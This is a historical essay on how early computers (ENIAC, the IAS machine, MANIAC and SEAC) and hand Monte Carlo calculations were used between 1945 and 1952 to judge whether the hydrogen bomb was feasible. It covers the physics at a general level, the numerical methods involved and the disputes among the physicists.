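# ENIAC, MANIAC and the hydrogen bomb calculations

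## Why the hydrogen bomb needed so much calculation

Between 1945 and 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann and physicists at Los Alamos, the American nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico, used the first electronic computers to find out whether a hydrogen bomb could work. Their problem was the first large job on ENIAC, the electronic computer that the University of Pennsylvania built for the US Army, and they later helped build faster machines for the same work. The United States set off its first full-scale hydrogen bomb, code-named Mike, on 1 November 1952. Two books have made the story widely known. Richard Rhodes's *Dark Sun* (1995) is a history of the American and Soviet hydrogen bombs, and George Dyson's *Turing's Cathedral* (2012) is a history of the computer that von Neumann and his engineers built at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. Writers often cite the episode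 as proof that weapons and computing advance each other. Whether it proves that depends partly on what the physicists had to calculate and why their existing tools could not do it.

### Fission, fusion and the Super

An atomic bomb works by fission. When a neutron strikes the nucleus of a uranium or plutonium atom, the nucleus splits and releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other nuclei. In a small lump of metal, most of the neutrons escape through the surface and the reaction dies out. Above a certain mass, called the critical mass, each generation of neutrons is larger than the last.

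A hydrogen bomb gets much of its energy from fusion, the joining of light nuclei into heavier ones. Nuclei are positively charged and repel each other, so they join only if they collide at great speed, which requires temperatures of many millions of degrees. In 1941 the physicist Enrico Fermi suggested to his colleague Edward Teller that a fission explosion might supply the heat, as *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) recounts. Teller took up the idea, although nobody had yet built a fission bomb. In his design, which became known as the Super, a fission bomb would ignite a mass of liquid deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen that chemists can extract cheaply from water. The Soviet Union pursued the same scheme, and *The first dozen years of the history of ITEP Theoretical Physics Laboratory* (2012), a history of a Soviet institute, describes it as a long tube of deuterium with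 an atomic bomb at one end. A longer tube would give a bigger explosion, with no obvious upper limit.

Deuterium is hard to ignite, so at a conference in Berkeley in the summer of 1942 the physicist Emil Konopinski proposed adding tritium, a still heavier form of hydrogen. At low energies, deuterium reacts with tritium about a hundred times as readily as with itself. But tritium decays with a half-life of 12 years, and reactors make it only in small amounts, so a bomb that needed a lot of it would be impractical.

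Los Alamos' *Status of the Thermonuclear Program* (1950) described the problem as "whether a flame will propagate down a cylinder of pure deuterium". The answer depended mainly on whether the burning fuel gained heat faster than it lost it. Fuel gains heat when fast particles from the fusion reactions collide with their surroundings. It loses heat when electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past nuclei, an effect called bremsstrahlung, which *Applications of Nuclear Physics* (2017) names as the main consideration in setting the minimum conditions for fusion to ignite. Electrons also lose energy through the inverse Compton effect, in which they collide with particles of light from the fission bomb. Some heat leaks into the cold fuel and the walls, and the fuel cools as it expands. The burning goes out if these losses exceed the gains, but otherwise the temperature rises, the reactions speed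 up and the burning spreads to the neighboring fuel.

Early estimates were too optimistic. The physicist Hans Bethe checked Teller's figures at Berkeley and found that Teller had ignored the inverse Compton effect, according to *Igniting the Light Elements* (Fitzpatrick, 1999), a history of the project written with access to the laboratory's archives. Early in 1944 Teller, von Neumann and the physicist Jane Roberg calculated how much energy this effect would drain, and concluded that a fission bomb could not start the reaction in pure deuterium placed inside it. They still hoped that deuterium mixed with tritium would burn.

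The Super needed so much calculation because its energy gains and losses were close. Carson Mark, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, wrote in *A Short Account of Los Alamos Theoretical Work on Thermonuclear Weapons, 1946-1950* (1974) that physicists knew by the spring of 1946 that the two were "comparable". Had there been a large margin, he explained, the rough estimates of the time would have been enough to establish it. As an illustration, if fusion supplied ten units of heat for every unit lost, an estimate wrong by a factor of two would still give the right answer, but if it supplied only 1.1 units, an error of 15 per cent on either side could reverse the answer.

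### Why a fission bomb was easier

Physicists could show that a fission bomb was feasible with a modest number of laboratory measurements and some fairly elementary theory. They did the heavy wartime calculations at Los Alamos to choose a good design and predict its yield. For the Super, Mark argues, "the very proof of feasibility" required a detailed calculation of the whole explosion.

One reason is that many of the processes affect each other. Temperature sets the rate of fusion. Fusion releases heat and neutrons, and the neutrons deposit their energy elsewhere. Heat raises the pressure, pressure moves the fuel, and the movement changes the density, which alters both the rate of fusion and the loss of energy by radiation. All of this varies with place and time. Until the end of 1947 the theorists kept the problem manageable by leaving out some of the effects, but then they decided that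 only a calculation that included all the important ones together would be useful.

The fission bomb ignites the fusion fuel partway through its own explosion. To calculate how the fuel burns, physicists must first calculate the fission explosion up to that moment, in more detail than they would need to design a fission bomb.

Experiments offered little help. During the war, physicists could correct their theory as they went by measuring critical masses in the laboratory and observing how explosives compressed metal. The only comparable test for the Super was a full-scale nuclear explosion. A success would have been conclusive, but a failure might have meant only that the designers had picked the wrong arrangement or had not made the fuel hot enough. As late as 1952, Bethe still held in his *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* that the final decision on whether liquid deuterium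 would burn had to wait for a full machine calculation.

Some of this calculation was specific to the Super design. Mark notes that the design that replaced it in 1951 needed less calculation, though still far more than a fission weapon.

### Turning an explosion into arithmetic

Equations for a changing, moving fluid rarely have solutions that can be written as a formula, but dividing space into zones and time into short steps makes it possible to calculate approximate ones. Rudolf Peierls, a physicist working for the British, explained such a method to the Los Alamos staff in February 1944. *On the origins of Lagrangian hydrodynamic methods* (Morgan and Archer, 2021) describes how Peierls assumed the state of the air in a blast wave was known at a chain of points, estimated what it would be a moment later, and repeated the process.

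Von Neumann published a scheme of the same general kind that March. For a fluid moving along a line, it amounts to this rule for the boundaries between zones:

$$X_i^{n+1} = 2X_i^{n} - X_i^{n-1} - (\Delta t)^2\,\frac{p_{i+1/2}^{n} - p_{i-1/2}^{n}}{\Delta m}$$

Here $X_i^n$ is the position of boundary $i$ at time step $n$, the two $p$'s are the pressures in the zones on either side of it, $\Delta t$ is the length of a step and $\Delta m$ is the mass in a zone. The last term accelerates the boundary away from the side with higher pressure; without it, the boundary would keep moving at its present speed. Once all the boundaries have moved, each zone's new volume gives its new pressure, and the next step can begin. All of these calculations use only addition and multiplication.

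Each time step must be shorter than the time a sound wave takes to cross a zone, or the errors grow until the answer is meaningless. Mathematicians call this limit the Courant condition. Peierls, who did not know of it, found it by trial. Because of this limit, halving the width of the zones for more detail doubles both the number of zones and the number of steps, which quadruples the work.

An invented example gives the scale. Take 50 zones and 1,000 time steps, and allow 20 multiplications per zone and step, since a Super calculation must follow heat and radiation as well as movement:

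$$50 \times 1{,}000 \times 20 = 1{,}000{,}000 \text{ multiplications}$$

At ENIAC's rate of 333 multiplications a second, a million multiplications take about 50 minutes. Assuming a person with a desk calculator needs ten seconds for each one, the same work takes about 2,780 hours, or 347 eight-hour days, so ENIAC is about 3,300 times as fast. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Computing on the mesa* (2020) gives a comparison from practice, 20 hours by hand against 30 seconds on ENIAC, a factor of 2,400.

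The example leaves out additions, copying, checking and the time to set up the machine. It is also small enough that twenty people working in parallel could finish it in about three and a half five-day weeks, if nobody made a mistake. But it treats space as a single line. Adding 50 zones in a second direction, with the same number of steps, would raise the count to 50 million multiplications, which would take ENIAC about 42 hours and the twenty people more than three years of five-day weeks. Each run also tests only one arrangement of the fuel.

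### Computing at Los Alamos during the war

Los Alamos did arithmetic on a large scale before it had any electronic machine. In the summer of 1943 the mathematician Donald Flanders set up a group of human computers, people employed to do long calculations on desk calculators. Most were scientists' wives at first, and members of the Women's Army Corps later took over. Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, describes how Mary Frankel prepared their work by breaking every operation into steps. To average two numbers, the computer got a sheet with rows for the first number, the second number, their sum and half the sum. For long jobs the group divided the labour, and the Department of Energy's *Computers*, a page on the Manhattan Project, mentions one woman who only added, one who only divided and one who only cubed.

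Hand computing was too slow even for fission bombs. Dana Mitchell, who was in charge of buying equipment, estimated that one calculation for an early bomb design would take the human computers six to eight months, compared with three or four weeks on IBM's punched-card machines. Businesses used these machines for accounting, but Mitchell had seen astronomers at Columbia University use them for science. The machines reached Los Alamos on 4 April 1944. The army would not reveal where the machines were going, so IBM could not send anyone to install them, and the physicists Richard Feynman, Stanley Frankel and Eldred Nelson assembled them instead.

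By then the laboratory's most pressing problem was implosion, the use of explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until it becomes critical. *From Mars to Minerva* (Seidel, 1996) explains that each point in the calculation had its own card, with numbers recorded as holes, and a full deck represented the state of the implosion at one instant. Operators put the deck through about a dozen machine operations, such as multiplying, sorting and copying, to produce the deck for the next instant, and then repeated the process.

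Feynman staged a race between the machines and the human computers. In *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021), Lewis calls the first two days a near tie. After that the people tired and the machines pulled ahead.

Accounts disagree about how long the first implosion calculation took. Archer says it ran from April to May 1944, while Los Alamos National Laboratory says it took three months. Later calculations went faster. Feynman got permission to tell the soldiers who ran the machines what the work was for, and they kept idle machines busy by running up to three problems at once on cards of different colours. Output went from less than one problem a month to 12 between April and July 1945.

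The claim that weapons and computing drive each other applies even to the years before anyone at Los Alamos had used an electronic computer. The laboratory first borrowed a technology that offices and astronomers had already shaped, but within months it was asking for changes. In June 1944 Nelson persuaded IBM to build special machines that could divide, or multiply three numbers together.

Implosion work filled the machines, so the Super got little of this capacity. In April 1945 Teller asked the laboratory's director, Robert Oppenheimer, for permission to run the Super calculations on punched-card equipment at Columbia instead.

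### Von Neumann and ENIAC

A better machine was nearly ready, and von Neumann had heard of it by chance. In the summer of 1944, Herman Goldstine, a mathematician who helped direct the ENIAC project for the army, was waiting for a train at Aberdeen, Maryland, when he saw von Neumann, whom he had never met, and introduced himself. In an account that Fitzpatrick quotes, Goldstine recalled that the conversation was relaxed until von Neumann learned that Goldstine was working on an electronic computer capable of 333 multiplications a second. Goldstine said it then felt like an oral examination for a doctorate. Soon afterwards the two went to Philadelphia to see the machine.

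The army paid for ENIAC to get firing tables for new artillery. The hydrogen bomb had no part in its origin, and construction was well under way when von Neumann first saw it. The machine was finished too late for the war. It contained about 18,000 vacuum tubes, weighed 30 tons and took up more than 1,000 square feet. The tubes tended to burn out as they warmed up, so the engineers avoided switching the machine off. Operators set up each new problem by plugging in cables and setting switches by hand.

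ENIAC was fast, but its memory held only twenty ten-digit numbers. The example above, with only a position, a density and a temperature for each of its 50 zones, needs 150. ENIAC had to punch whatever did not fit onto cards and read it back in later, and the physicists had to simplify their equations to fit these limits.

Von Neumann told colleagues at Los Alamos about ENIAC in January 1945 and later secured time on it for the laboratory. Frankel and the physicist Nicholas Metropolis visited the machine that summer. Near the end of the year, with ENIAC almost finished, they began preparing the Super calculations to run on it.

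## What ENIAC and the hand calculations showed about the Super, 1945–1950

### The first run

Frankel, Metropolis and the chemist Anthony Turkevich ran the Super problem on ENIAC for about six weeks, from December 1945 to January 1946. The engineers had not quite finished the machine, which helps explain how von Neumann got time on it. Metropolis told Aspray (1987, *An Interview with Nicolas C. Metropolis*) that the army got a much more thorough test of its machine in return, because the Super problem used about 95 per cent of ENIAC's control circuits, while the army's firing tables would have used perhaps a quarter.

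The physicists wanted to know whether a heated mixture of deuterium and tritium would keep burning and ignite pure deuterium. They described the fuel with three partial differential equations, which relate how quantities change over time to how they vary across space. ENIAC could handle these equations in only one spatial dimension. Each case began with a different temperature pattern and share of tritium.

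To start a case, the physicists punched the initial conditions onto a set of cards. ENIAC then calculated the state of the fuel one point at a time and punched a card for each, at about one a second. Each pass through all the points moved the problem forward by one time step and took about a minute, which suggests that there were around sixty points. ENIAC did not need people to work out the position of a shock wave by hand between steps, as the wartime implosion calculations had.

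Fitzpatrick puts the total at one million cards. Punching them at one a second would take 278 hours, or less than 12 days of continuous running. Much of the remaining time was probably spent setting up the problem and repairing the machine, since Metropolis remembered hunting for dead tubes and bad solder joints. The engineers who helped him knew the equations but not their purpose. They ran the problem as a demonstration for visitors, confident that nobody could guess what it was.

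To fit the problem on ENIAC, the physicists left out several effects. They ignored the inverse Compton effect, although Teller's group had known since 1944 how damaging it was. They also ignored the escape of fast neutrons through the sides of the fuel, which Teller later called the most serious simplification. Both omissions made the fuel look easier to burn. The physicists also left out two effects that help the fuel burn. Radiation already in the fuel reduces the energy lost by bremsstrahlung, and radiation from the hot fuel warms the cold fuel nearby. Without a calculation that included all four effects, nobody could tell whether the simplifications together made the Super look more or less feasible than it was.

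In their classified report, Frankel, Metropolis and Turkevich called the work an exercise and a test of ENIAC, and wrote that much of the time should be "written off to education".

This run was a calculation for the Super. Metropolis told Aspray that the problem was thermonuclear, and Fitzpatrick cites the classified report under the title *Ignition of Deuterium-Tritium Mixtures*. Metropolis gave conflicting answers in a later interview with Rhodes, *Nicholas Metropolis' Interview* (1993). He agreed when Rhodes asked whether the run had dealt with implosion. But when Rhodes later asked whether there had been Super calculations in 1945, Metropolis replied that this was what he and his colleagues had done on ENIAC.

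### The 1946 conference

Teller persuaded Oppenheimer to approve a secret conference on the results, held at Los Alamos on 18–20 April 1946. The 31 people present included von Neumann and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who was spying for the Soviet Union. They discussed a rough design from the previous September, which the group had probably chosen because it was easy to analyse, with less thought for whether anyone could build it.

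The conference report concluded that "it is likely that a super-bomb can be constructed and will work." It estimated that less than 400 grams of tritium would be enough to ignite the bomb, but Fitzpatrick found that this estimate was based on a minority of the ENIAC cases. The report added that only a full test could settle whether the bomb would work, and that someone still had to calculate how far the explosion would spread through the deuterium.

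The physicist Robert Serber, who was there, thought the conclusion overstated. He told Fitzpatrick in 1996 that it had described success as "almost certain", and that he and Teller had gone through the text and agreed to tone down its more extreme statements. When the report reached him in Berkeley a couple of months later, he found none of the changes. The word in the final text is "likely", so after fifty years Serber may have remembered the wording as stronger than it was.

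Others who attended disagreed about what ENIAC had shown. Turkevich remembered unpromising results that dampened the mood. Metropolis told Rhodes that he and Frankel had found the results encouraging, though he accepted that some attendees were less hopeful than the report. Mark wrote that the conference left the main question unanswered, although most people working on it believed that some design of this kind would explode.

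Serber's objection was sound, whatever its exact wording, because a one-dimensional calculation that left out two important losses could not show that a whole bomb was likely to work. Teller soon became more cautious. When he reviewed the subject in 1947, the ENIAC calculation was still the only large machine calculation of the Super, and he and his colleagues now took it to mean that ignition would need more than 400 grams of tritium. He recommended waiting about two years before deciding whether to make a major effort.

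### A new way to program ENIAC

By the end of 1946 Los Alamos had only eight theorists on its staff, and its first priority was to improve fission bombs. The laboratory's next big calculations on ENIAC served that purpose and used the Monte Carlo method, which estimates the outcome of a complicated process by following many randomly chosen cases.

The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam thought of the Monte Carlo method in 1946 while playing solitaire as he recovered from a brain illness. Summerscales (2023) explains in *Hitting the Jackpot* that a pack of cards has about $8 \times 10^{67}$ possible orders, so the chance of winning is very hard to calculate, but anyone can play a hundred games and count the wins. Ulam saw that the same approach would work for neutrons in a bomb. He discussed it with von Neumann on a long car journey, and in March 1947 von Neumann sent the physicist Robert Richtmyer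 a plan for such a calculation in 81 steps.

Setting up every problem on ENIAC with cables and switches limited how complicated a program could be. During 1947 von Neumann, Herman and Adele Goldstine, army staff and a team of contractors led by the programmer Jean Bartik planned a way to wire the machine once to carry out a fixed set of coded instructions. Programmers would then enter those codes on its function tables, banks of switches meant for storing numbers. Metropolis completed the first version in the spring of 1948, after the army had moved ENIAC to Aberdeen.

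A program could now repeat a block of instructions, choose between two paths, or jump to a shared routine and back. Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC* (2014), identify the Monte Carlo program as the first program written in this modern style to run on any computer.

Klara von Neumann, John's wife, did most of the coding, though she had studied no mathematics beyond school. Her handwritten code for the second version of the program fills 28 pages and contains about 840 instructions. Fitzpatrick credits the first Monte Carlo run to Metropolis and Adele Goldstine. Haigh and colleagues, who had stronger evidence from ENIAC's daily log and the von Neumann papers, found that Klara von Neumann spent a month at Aberdeen running the program with Metropolis.

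### Following one neutron

The program represented a bomb as a ball surrounded by shells, each with its own mixture of materials. Because the arrangement was the same in every direction, four numbers were enough to describe a neutron's movement: its distance from the centre, its angle to the radius, its speed and the time. The following example uses invented figures and modern notation but keeps the 1948 program's order of events.

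1. ENIAC reads a neutron's card. From the neutron's speed and the surrounding material, it looks up how likely the different kinds of collision are. Suppose that neutrons travel 4 cm between collisions on average.
2. ENIAC generates a random number between 0 and 1, say 0.30, to decide how far this neutron will go. The chance of travelling at least a distance $d$ without a collision is $e^{-d/4}$. Setting this equal to 0.30 gives $d = -4 \ln 0.30 \approx 4.8$ cm.
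3. The edge of the shell is 6 cm away, so the neutron collides before reaching it. ENIAC also checks that the collision comes before the next "census", a fixed moment at which the physicists want a record of every neutron.
4. Another random number decides what kind of collision it is. Suppose that 70 per cent of collisions scatter the neutron, 20 per cent cause fission and 10 per cent absorb it. A number up to 0.70 then means scattering, and one between 0.70 and 0.90 means fission. ENIAC gets 0.62, so it gives the neutron a new direction and speed and goes back to the table of collisions.
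5. At the next collision the number is 0.81, which means fission. ENIAC punches a card that records the event and how many neutrons it released. The operators feed the card back in, and ENIAC follows each new neutron in the same way.

A neutron that survived until the census got a card for the next period, while one that escaped from the bomb or was absorbed was dropped from the calculation. Before each period the operators copied or removed cards to bring the number back to 100, because a growing chain reaction would otherwise have produced too many cards to handle. The physicists could still work out from the discarded and surviving cards how fast the real number of neutrons would rise or fall, which largely determines how efficient a fission bomb is.

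ENIAC made its own random numbers by squaring a long number and keeping the middle digits. In a four-digit example, 3271 squared is 10,699,441, and the middle four digits, 6994, become the next number. These numbers were not truly random, but reading random numbers from cards would have been far slower.

The spring run ended on 10 May 1948, after ENIAC had worked through seven problems and 160 census periods and punched more than 20,000 cards. Von Neumann called the method "clearly a 100% success". A second run that autumn produced about 100,000 cards.

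Fitzpatrick, who had access to classified progress reports, found that the 1948 runs concerned fission bombs. Haigh and colleagues agree, although Summerscales gives the hydrogen bomb as the method's first application. The spring run mainly tested the technique, and the autumn run dealt with actual fission weapons. These runs could help the Super only indirectly, by improving knowledge of the fission bomb meant to ignite it. They were also less reliable than von Neumann's enthusiasm suggests. Early in 1949 Metropolis found that one of the autumn problems was wrong and had to be repeated, and Mark complained that ENIAC had still not got beyond "an experimental stage" in serious work for the laboratory.

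### The hand calculations of 1950

In late 1948 Ulam and von Neumann proposed a new calculation of the Super. The group that prepared it planned to include the effects left out three years earlier. Von Neumann thought the calculation would take about six months on the fastest machines then running. Ulam suggested that 50 to 100 human computers might do it in the same time, but Los Alamos did not have that many. The von Neumanns, physicists Foster and Cerda Evans, and others designed the calculation for the IAS machine, von Neumann's new computer in Princeton. When that machine fell behind schedule, they simplified the problem to fit ENIAC.

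The question was urgent by then because the Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb in 1949, and President Truman had directed in January 1950 that work on the hydrogen bomb go ahead.

Ulam and the mathematician Cornelius Everett simplified the plan and carried out a Monte Carlo calculation by hand rather than wait for a machine. They used slide rules and, as Metropolis told Rhodes, threw dice for the random numbers. They asked whether a mixture of half deuterium and half tritium could ignite a large mass of pure deuterium. By the end of February they had found that Teller's estimates of 300 to 600 grams of tritium were far too low, and they stopped because the model they had considered would fizzle.

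Everett then reduced the method to a routine that a human computer could follow. Josephine Elliott, Joan Houston and Ulam's wife Françoise calculated the next case. They assumed several hundred grams more tritium, but the deuterium still failed to ignite. Bethe looked over the figures that summer and thought that a kilogram of tritium would probably be necessary. He later wrote in his *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program* that the result made the "economic soundness" of the whole programme highly questionable.

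The Evanses, the von Neumanns and their colleagues ran the problem on ENIAC in the spring and summer of 1950, with two different fuel mixtures. Their first results agreed with the hand calculations. The outlook was so poor that they stopped when the laboratory's contract for machine time ran out. The agreement was a good check on the arithmetic and the random sampling, but Ulam and Everett had based the hand calculations on the same 1949 plan, so any mistake in the shared physics could have affected both sets of results.

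All this work was about starting the reaction. That summer Fermi and Ulam asked whether burning would spread along a cylinder of deuterium if something ignited it. Miriam Planck and Elliott did all the computing, for four cases with different assumptions, and the burning died out in every case. Bethe did not regard this approximate result as final, but he noted that more accurate measurements of the fusion reactions, made in 1951, had strengthened it.

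### Teller's defence

Teller blamed the uncertainty partly on the lack of fast computers. In May 1950 he wrote to von Neumann that the laboratory was in a "state of phenomenal ignorance" about the Super. That autumn he spoke to the General Advisory Committee, the scientists who advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency in charge of the weapons laboratories. He argued that the ENIAC calculations were too simple to be accurate, and that a full treatment of the heat and movement in the fuel might give a more favorable result. Fermi expected a more detailed calculation to confirm that the Super would fizzle.

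Teller was right that the models were too simple to rule out the Super. Its energy gains and losses were close enough for an omitted effect to matter, and some estimates later moved in his favour. In June 1951 the laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, reported that the inverse Compton effect looked less damaging than before and that the Super's prospects had improved slightly.

But the 1945–46 run was even cruder than the 1950 calculations, so if they were too simple to reject the Super, it was too simple to support the optimism of the 1946 report. Bethe judged in 1952 that the Super would remain an impractical and uneconomical weapon even if deuterium did turn out to burn. Metropolis, who thought Ulam's hand calculation too crude, told Rhodes that more powerful computers had shown by 1970 that the Super would work after all, but he did not identify the calculation.

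### Whether the first run misled the programme

The Los Alamos physicists learned from the first run how to use an electronic computer and how much more computing the Super would need. They learned little about whether the Super would work, as Frankel, Metropolis and Turkevich acknowledged. *Report of Conference on the Super* then misleadingly forecast success from a minority of favourable cases.

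The error probably did limited harm in the first few years. Mark records that three of the laboratory's eight theorists were working chiefly on thermonuclear problems in late 1946, and the effort shrank after the summer of 1947. The error mattered more when the programme expanded. According to Bethe's *Memorandum on the History of Thermonuclear Program*, Los Alamos resumed the work in 1949 using the theoretical assumptions of 1946, and Truman gave his order about a month before Ulam and Everett had their answer. Truman was responding to the Soviet bomb and might have decided the same way with better figures. But when he committed the laboratory to a full-scale effort, its only worked-out design rested on estimates that would soon prove wrong.

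Ulam and Everett corrected those estimates by hand, using slide rules and dice that were already available in 1946. But they also used the Monte Carlo method and the 1949 plan, both of which came from thinking about what electronic computers could do.

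## The new computers and the first hydrogen bomb test, 1946–1952

### The IAS machine

By the time ENIAC finished its first run on the Super, von Neumann was already planning a better computer. In late 1945 he gathered a small group of engineers at the Institute for Advanced Study, a private centre for theoretical research in Princeton. He told its director, Frank Aydelotte, that an "all-purpose, automatic, electronic computing machine" would cost about $100,000 a year for three years. Von Neumann argued, as quoted in Dyson's *An Artificially Created Universe*, that a purely scientific institution should build it because government laboratories were building machines for narrow purposes and a company would be influenced by its own past methods.

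Many of the Institute's scholars disliked the plan, which would triple the budget of the School of Mathematics. Elias Lowe, who studied ancient handwriting, cabled Aydelotte that mathematicians would enter his wing "over my dead body". Albert Einstein opposed a separate proposal to put a nuclear research laboratory in the Institute's woods because he feared secret war work and talk of "preventive" wars. Dyson says that Aydelotte and von Neumann hoped the computer would help the Institute win government contracts, which Einstein feared.

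The AEC, the Navy and the Army paid most of the cost of the Institute for Advanced Study's computer through contracts, according to the Institute's *Finding Aid for Director's Office*. Dyson puts the total cost at less than $1 million. The engineering team assembled in the summer of 1946, according to *An Interview with Willis H. Ware* (Ware and Stern, 1981). The machine began doing calculations in the summer of 1951, and the Institute dates its completion to January 1952.

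Its memory held 1,024 words of 40 binary digits each, some fifty times as many numbers as ENIAC could hold. Each word could store a number of about twelve decimal digits. The memory used 40 cathode-ray tubes, each storing one digit of every word. To fetch a word, the machine read the same position in all 40 tubes at once, which took 24 microseconds, while ENIAC took about a second to read each punched card.

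The memory also held the program. An instruction took 20 binary digits, ten for the operation and ten for the address of a word, so two instructions fitted in one word. The earlier example of 50 zones, with three numbers for each, would fill 150 words and leave room for about 1,700 instructions. A program could change its own instructions as it ran. For instance, it could add one to an address to apply the same few instructions to each zone in turn. But a grid of 50 by 50 zones would need 7,500 numbers, more than seven times the whole memory, so the machine still could not handle a detailed calculation in two dimensions.

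Historians differ on how far the machine was meant for weapons. The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005) describes it as a tool for the kind of calculation needed to design nuclear weapons. PBS's *How the nuclear bomb gave us the computer*, a feature on Dyson's book, reports that the team saw the bomb as a means to better computers. Both accounts can be true, because von Neumann wanted a general machine and also worked for Los Alamos. By early 1947 he, Teller and Richtmyer were discussing its use on the laboratory's problems. Weapons work helped to pay for the machine and made it urgent, but nothing in its logical design was specific to bombs. Meteorologists also used it, and on the night of 3 March 1953, during the months when it was running calculations for the Super, the biologist Nils Barricelli used it to start an experiment on artificial evolution.

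Von Neumann expected the machine to solve the Super problem quickly. In March 1949 he estimated that human computers would need about four years for the full problem. That May he wrote to Ulam that it looked like "a 24-30 hour problem for our future machine". According to Mark, the machine was not ready for the problem until about the end of 1952, and it calculated the first two cases between February and July 1953. Together they took three or four months of computing at eight hours a day. At 22 working days a month, that is roughly 260 to 350 hours per case, or about ten times von Neumann's estimate, though the problem may have grown in the meantime. Mark compared the amount of arithmetic with everything Los Alamos had done since 1943, excluding MANIAC's work. By the time the two cases were finished, the United States had already exploded a hydrogen bomb of a different design.

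### A copy for Los Alamos

The laboratory had wanted a computer of its own since 1946. In March 1947 Richtmyer urged Bradbury, the director, to build or buy "a really good electronic computing system" within 18 months. Von Neumann agreed in July 1948 that Los Alamos should have one, and thought it might be running by the end of 1949 or the first half of 1950. Mark told Fitzpatrick that von Neumann also kept encouraging his colleagues to expect his own machine sooner than it was ready, and the delays made some of them keener to build one themselves.

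In January 1949 Mark brought Metropolis back from the University of Chicago, where a computing project had failed to materialise, "to come and build a copy of the Princeton machine". Work on the copy, MANIAC, was under way by spring, although a housing shortage in Los Alamos made hiring difficult. MANIAC began running in March 1952, about two months after the Institute completed the original. Copying the design therefore saved Los Alamos little time, but it gave the laboratory a machine on site that it controlled.

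MANIAC used the logical plan that von Neumann, Herman Goldstine and the mathematician Arthur Burks had published in 1946. Anderson (1986) notes in *Scientific Uses of the MANIAC* that Metropolis's engineers, who started later than the Princeton team, avoided many of the problems that had delayed it. Metropolis's group also worked early on to make the machine easier to program. It soon had an assembler, a program that translates short written codes into the numerical instructions a computer executes. MANIAC could do up to 10,000 operations a second. Its operators learned to find errors by using a radio to listen to the machine's interference.

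The theorists did not spend the waiting years idle. From late 1947 Richtmyer prepared Hippo, a detailed calculation of how a fission bomb explodes, which the laboratory needed for both its fission and its hydrogen bomb work. Shock waves were one of the difficulties. In a shock, pressure jumps over a distance much thinner than a zone, and the step-by-step method described earlier breaks down there. In March 1948 von Neumann and Richtmyer solved this by adding an artificial pressure to each zone. In modern notation it is

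$$q = c^2 \rho\,(\Delta u)^2$$

while the zone is shrinking, and zero otherwise. Here $\rho$ is the density, $\Delta u$ is the difference in speed between the zone's two boundaries, and $c$ is a constant that sets how strongly the term acts. The extra pressure spreads the jump over several zones, so the computer can apply the same rule everywhere and nobody has to track the shock by hand. Mark wrote that the technique was "of profound value" in very many later calculations. The bomb problem had produced a general method before the machine it was meant for existed.

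Hippo took about two years to prepare. Richtmyer's team had hoped to run it in Princeton, but in early 1950 they used the SSEC, a large and slow IBM computer on public display in Manhattan.

### A new design

In January 1951 Ulam proposed using a fission bomb to compress the fusion fuel strongly. Teller was sceptical at first, but then realised that X-rays from the fission bomb could compress the fuel. The two issued a joint report in March. Their idea became known as the Teller–Ulam design, and it replaced the Super as the laboratory's best hope.

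Neither man needed an electronic computer to think of the idea. Time's *National Affairs* reports that Teller later singled out two steps toward the bomb: an imaginative suggestion by Ulam and a "fine calculation" by the physicist Frederic de Hoffmann. On 8 May 1951, Los Alamos used a fission explosion to ignite deuterium and tritium in a test code-named George. The test showed that a fission bomb could start fusion, but not that the reaction would spread through a large mass of deuterium.

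### Calculating Mike

Much of the work on that question fell to John Wheeler, a Princeton physicist who had spent a year at Los Alamos and wanted to go home. In the spring of 1951 he persuaded the AEC to pay for a group at Princeton, known as Matterhorn-B, to calculate how the new design would burn. He wrote to or telephoned 120 established theorists, but only one agreed to come, so he staffed the project mostly with young physicists. Wheeler meant to use the IAS machine, but it was not ready. His assistant Kenneth Ford described it in a memoir as fast, sleek and unreliable.

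Ford went instead to IBM's offices in New York, where he worked through the night, after the staff had left, on a card-programmed calculator that took its instructions from punched cards at about one a second. The AEC's General Advisory Committee met at the Institute for Advanced Study on 16–17 June 1951 to consider a test. Physics and History's *The New Super* (2020) reports that Wheeler had just begun his talk there when Ford tapped on the window and handed in a roll of graphs from the night's run, saying only "Looks good." Wheeler taped them to the blackboard. He called them the first "convincing evidence" that burning would spread through a device of the new type and consume much of its fuel.

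The committee recommended a test. Wheeler retold the story in an interview, Web of Stories' *November 1, 1952*, dating the meeting to May and saying that the graphs changed Oppenheimer's mind. He may have overstated their influence, since he was describing his own group's success and the committee also had the new design to consider. The calculation still helped win approval for the test, and it was done on a commercial card machine. Los Alamos had owned one of the same type since December 1949.

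The programme used almost every fast computer available to it for the later and more detailed work. Matterhorn's main machine was SEAC, at the National Bureau of Standards in Washington. It had about three kilobytes of memory and stored its program alongside its data, and Ford thought it was probably the best computer in the world in 1952. He checked its first results by hand, then spent many nights working on it during what he remembered as "a long hot summer". According to the National Security Archive, his group concentrated on the middle and late stages of the explosion, especially the burning of the fuel. In September 1952 Wheeler reported to Los Alamos that the device would probably burn very well.

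As soon as MANIAC ran, in the spring of 1952, theorists at Los Alamos used it to calculate the compression of the fuel, and the results pointed to success. They also ran problems on the factory floor in Philadelphia, using a UNIVAC, the first American computer designed for commercial sale. Mark recalled that for a period in 1952, MANIAC, SEAC and a UNIVAC were all working essentially full-time on the new bomb. Wheeler (2008), in *Computing and the H-bomb. Marshall Rosenbluth, John Sheldon*, said that his project took up a "substantial fraction" of the country's computing facilities.

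MANIAC came late, however. Mark dates essentially all the calculations for Mike's design to the year from mid-1951 to mid-1952, and MANIAC ran for only the last few months of that year. By the summer of 1952 Fermi was using it to study how subatomic particles scatter.

Ford's final calculations on SEAC predicted a yield of 7 megatons, according to his letter to Physics Today, *Author clarifies credit for H-bomb calculations* (2015). Mike exploded on 1 November 1952 with a yield of 10.4 megatons, so the prediction was about a third too low. Officials planning for the blast had expected only 4 to 5 megatons and treated anything above 10 as a remote possibility. Ford's figure was far from precise, but it was good given that he could model the burning in only one dimension at a time, either outwards from the axis or along it. Mike's designers did not depend on precision, because they had overbuilt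 the device to make sure that the fusion reaction went far enough.

### The sixty-day run

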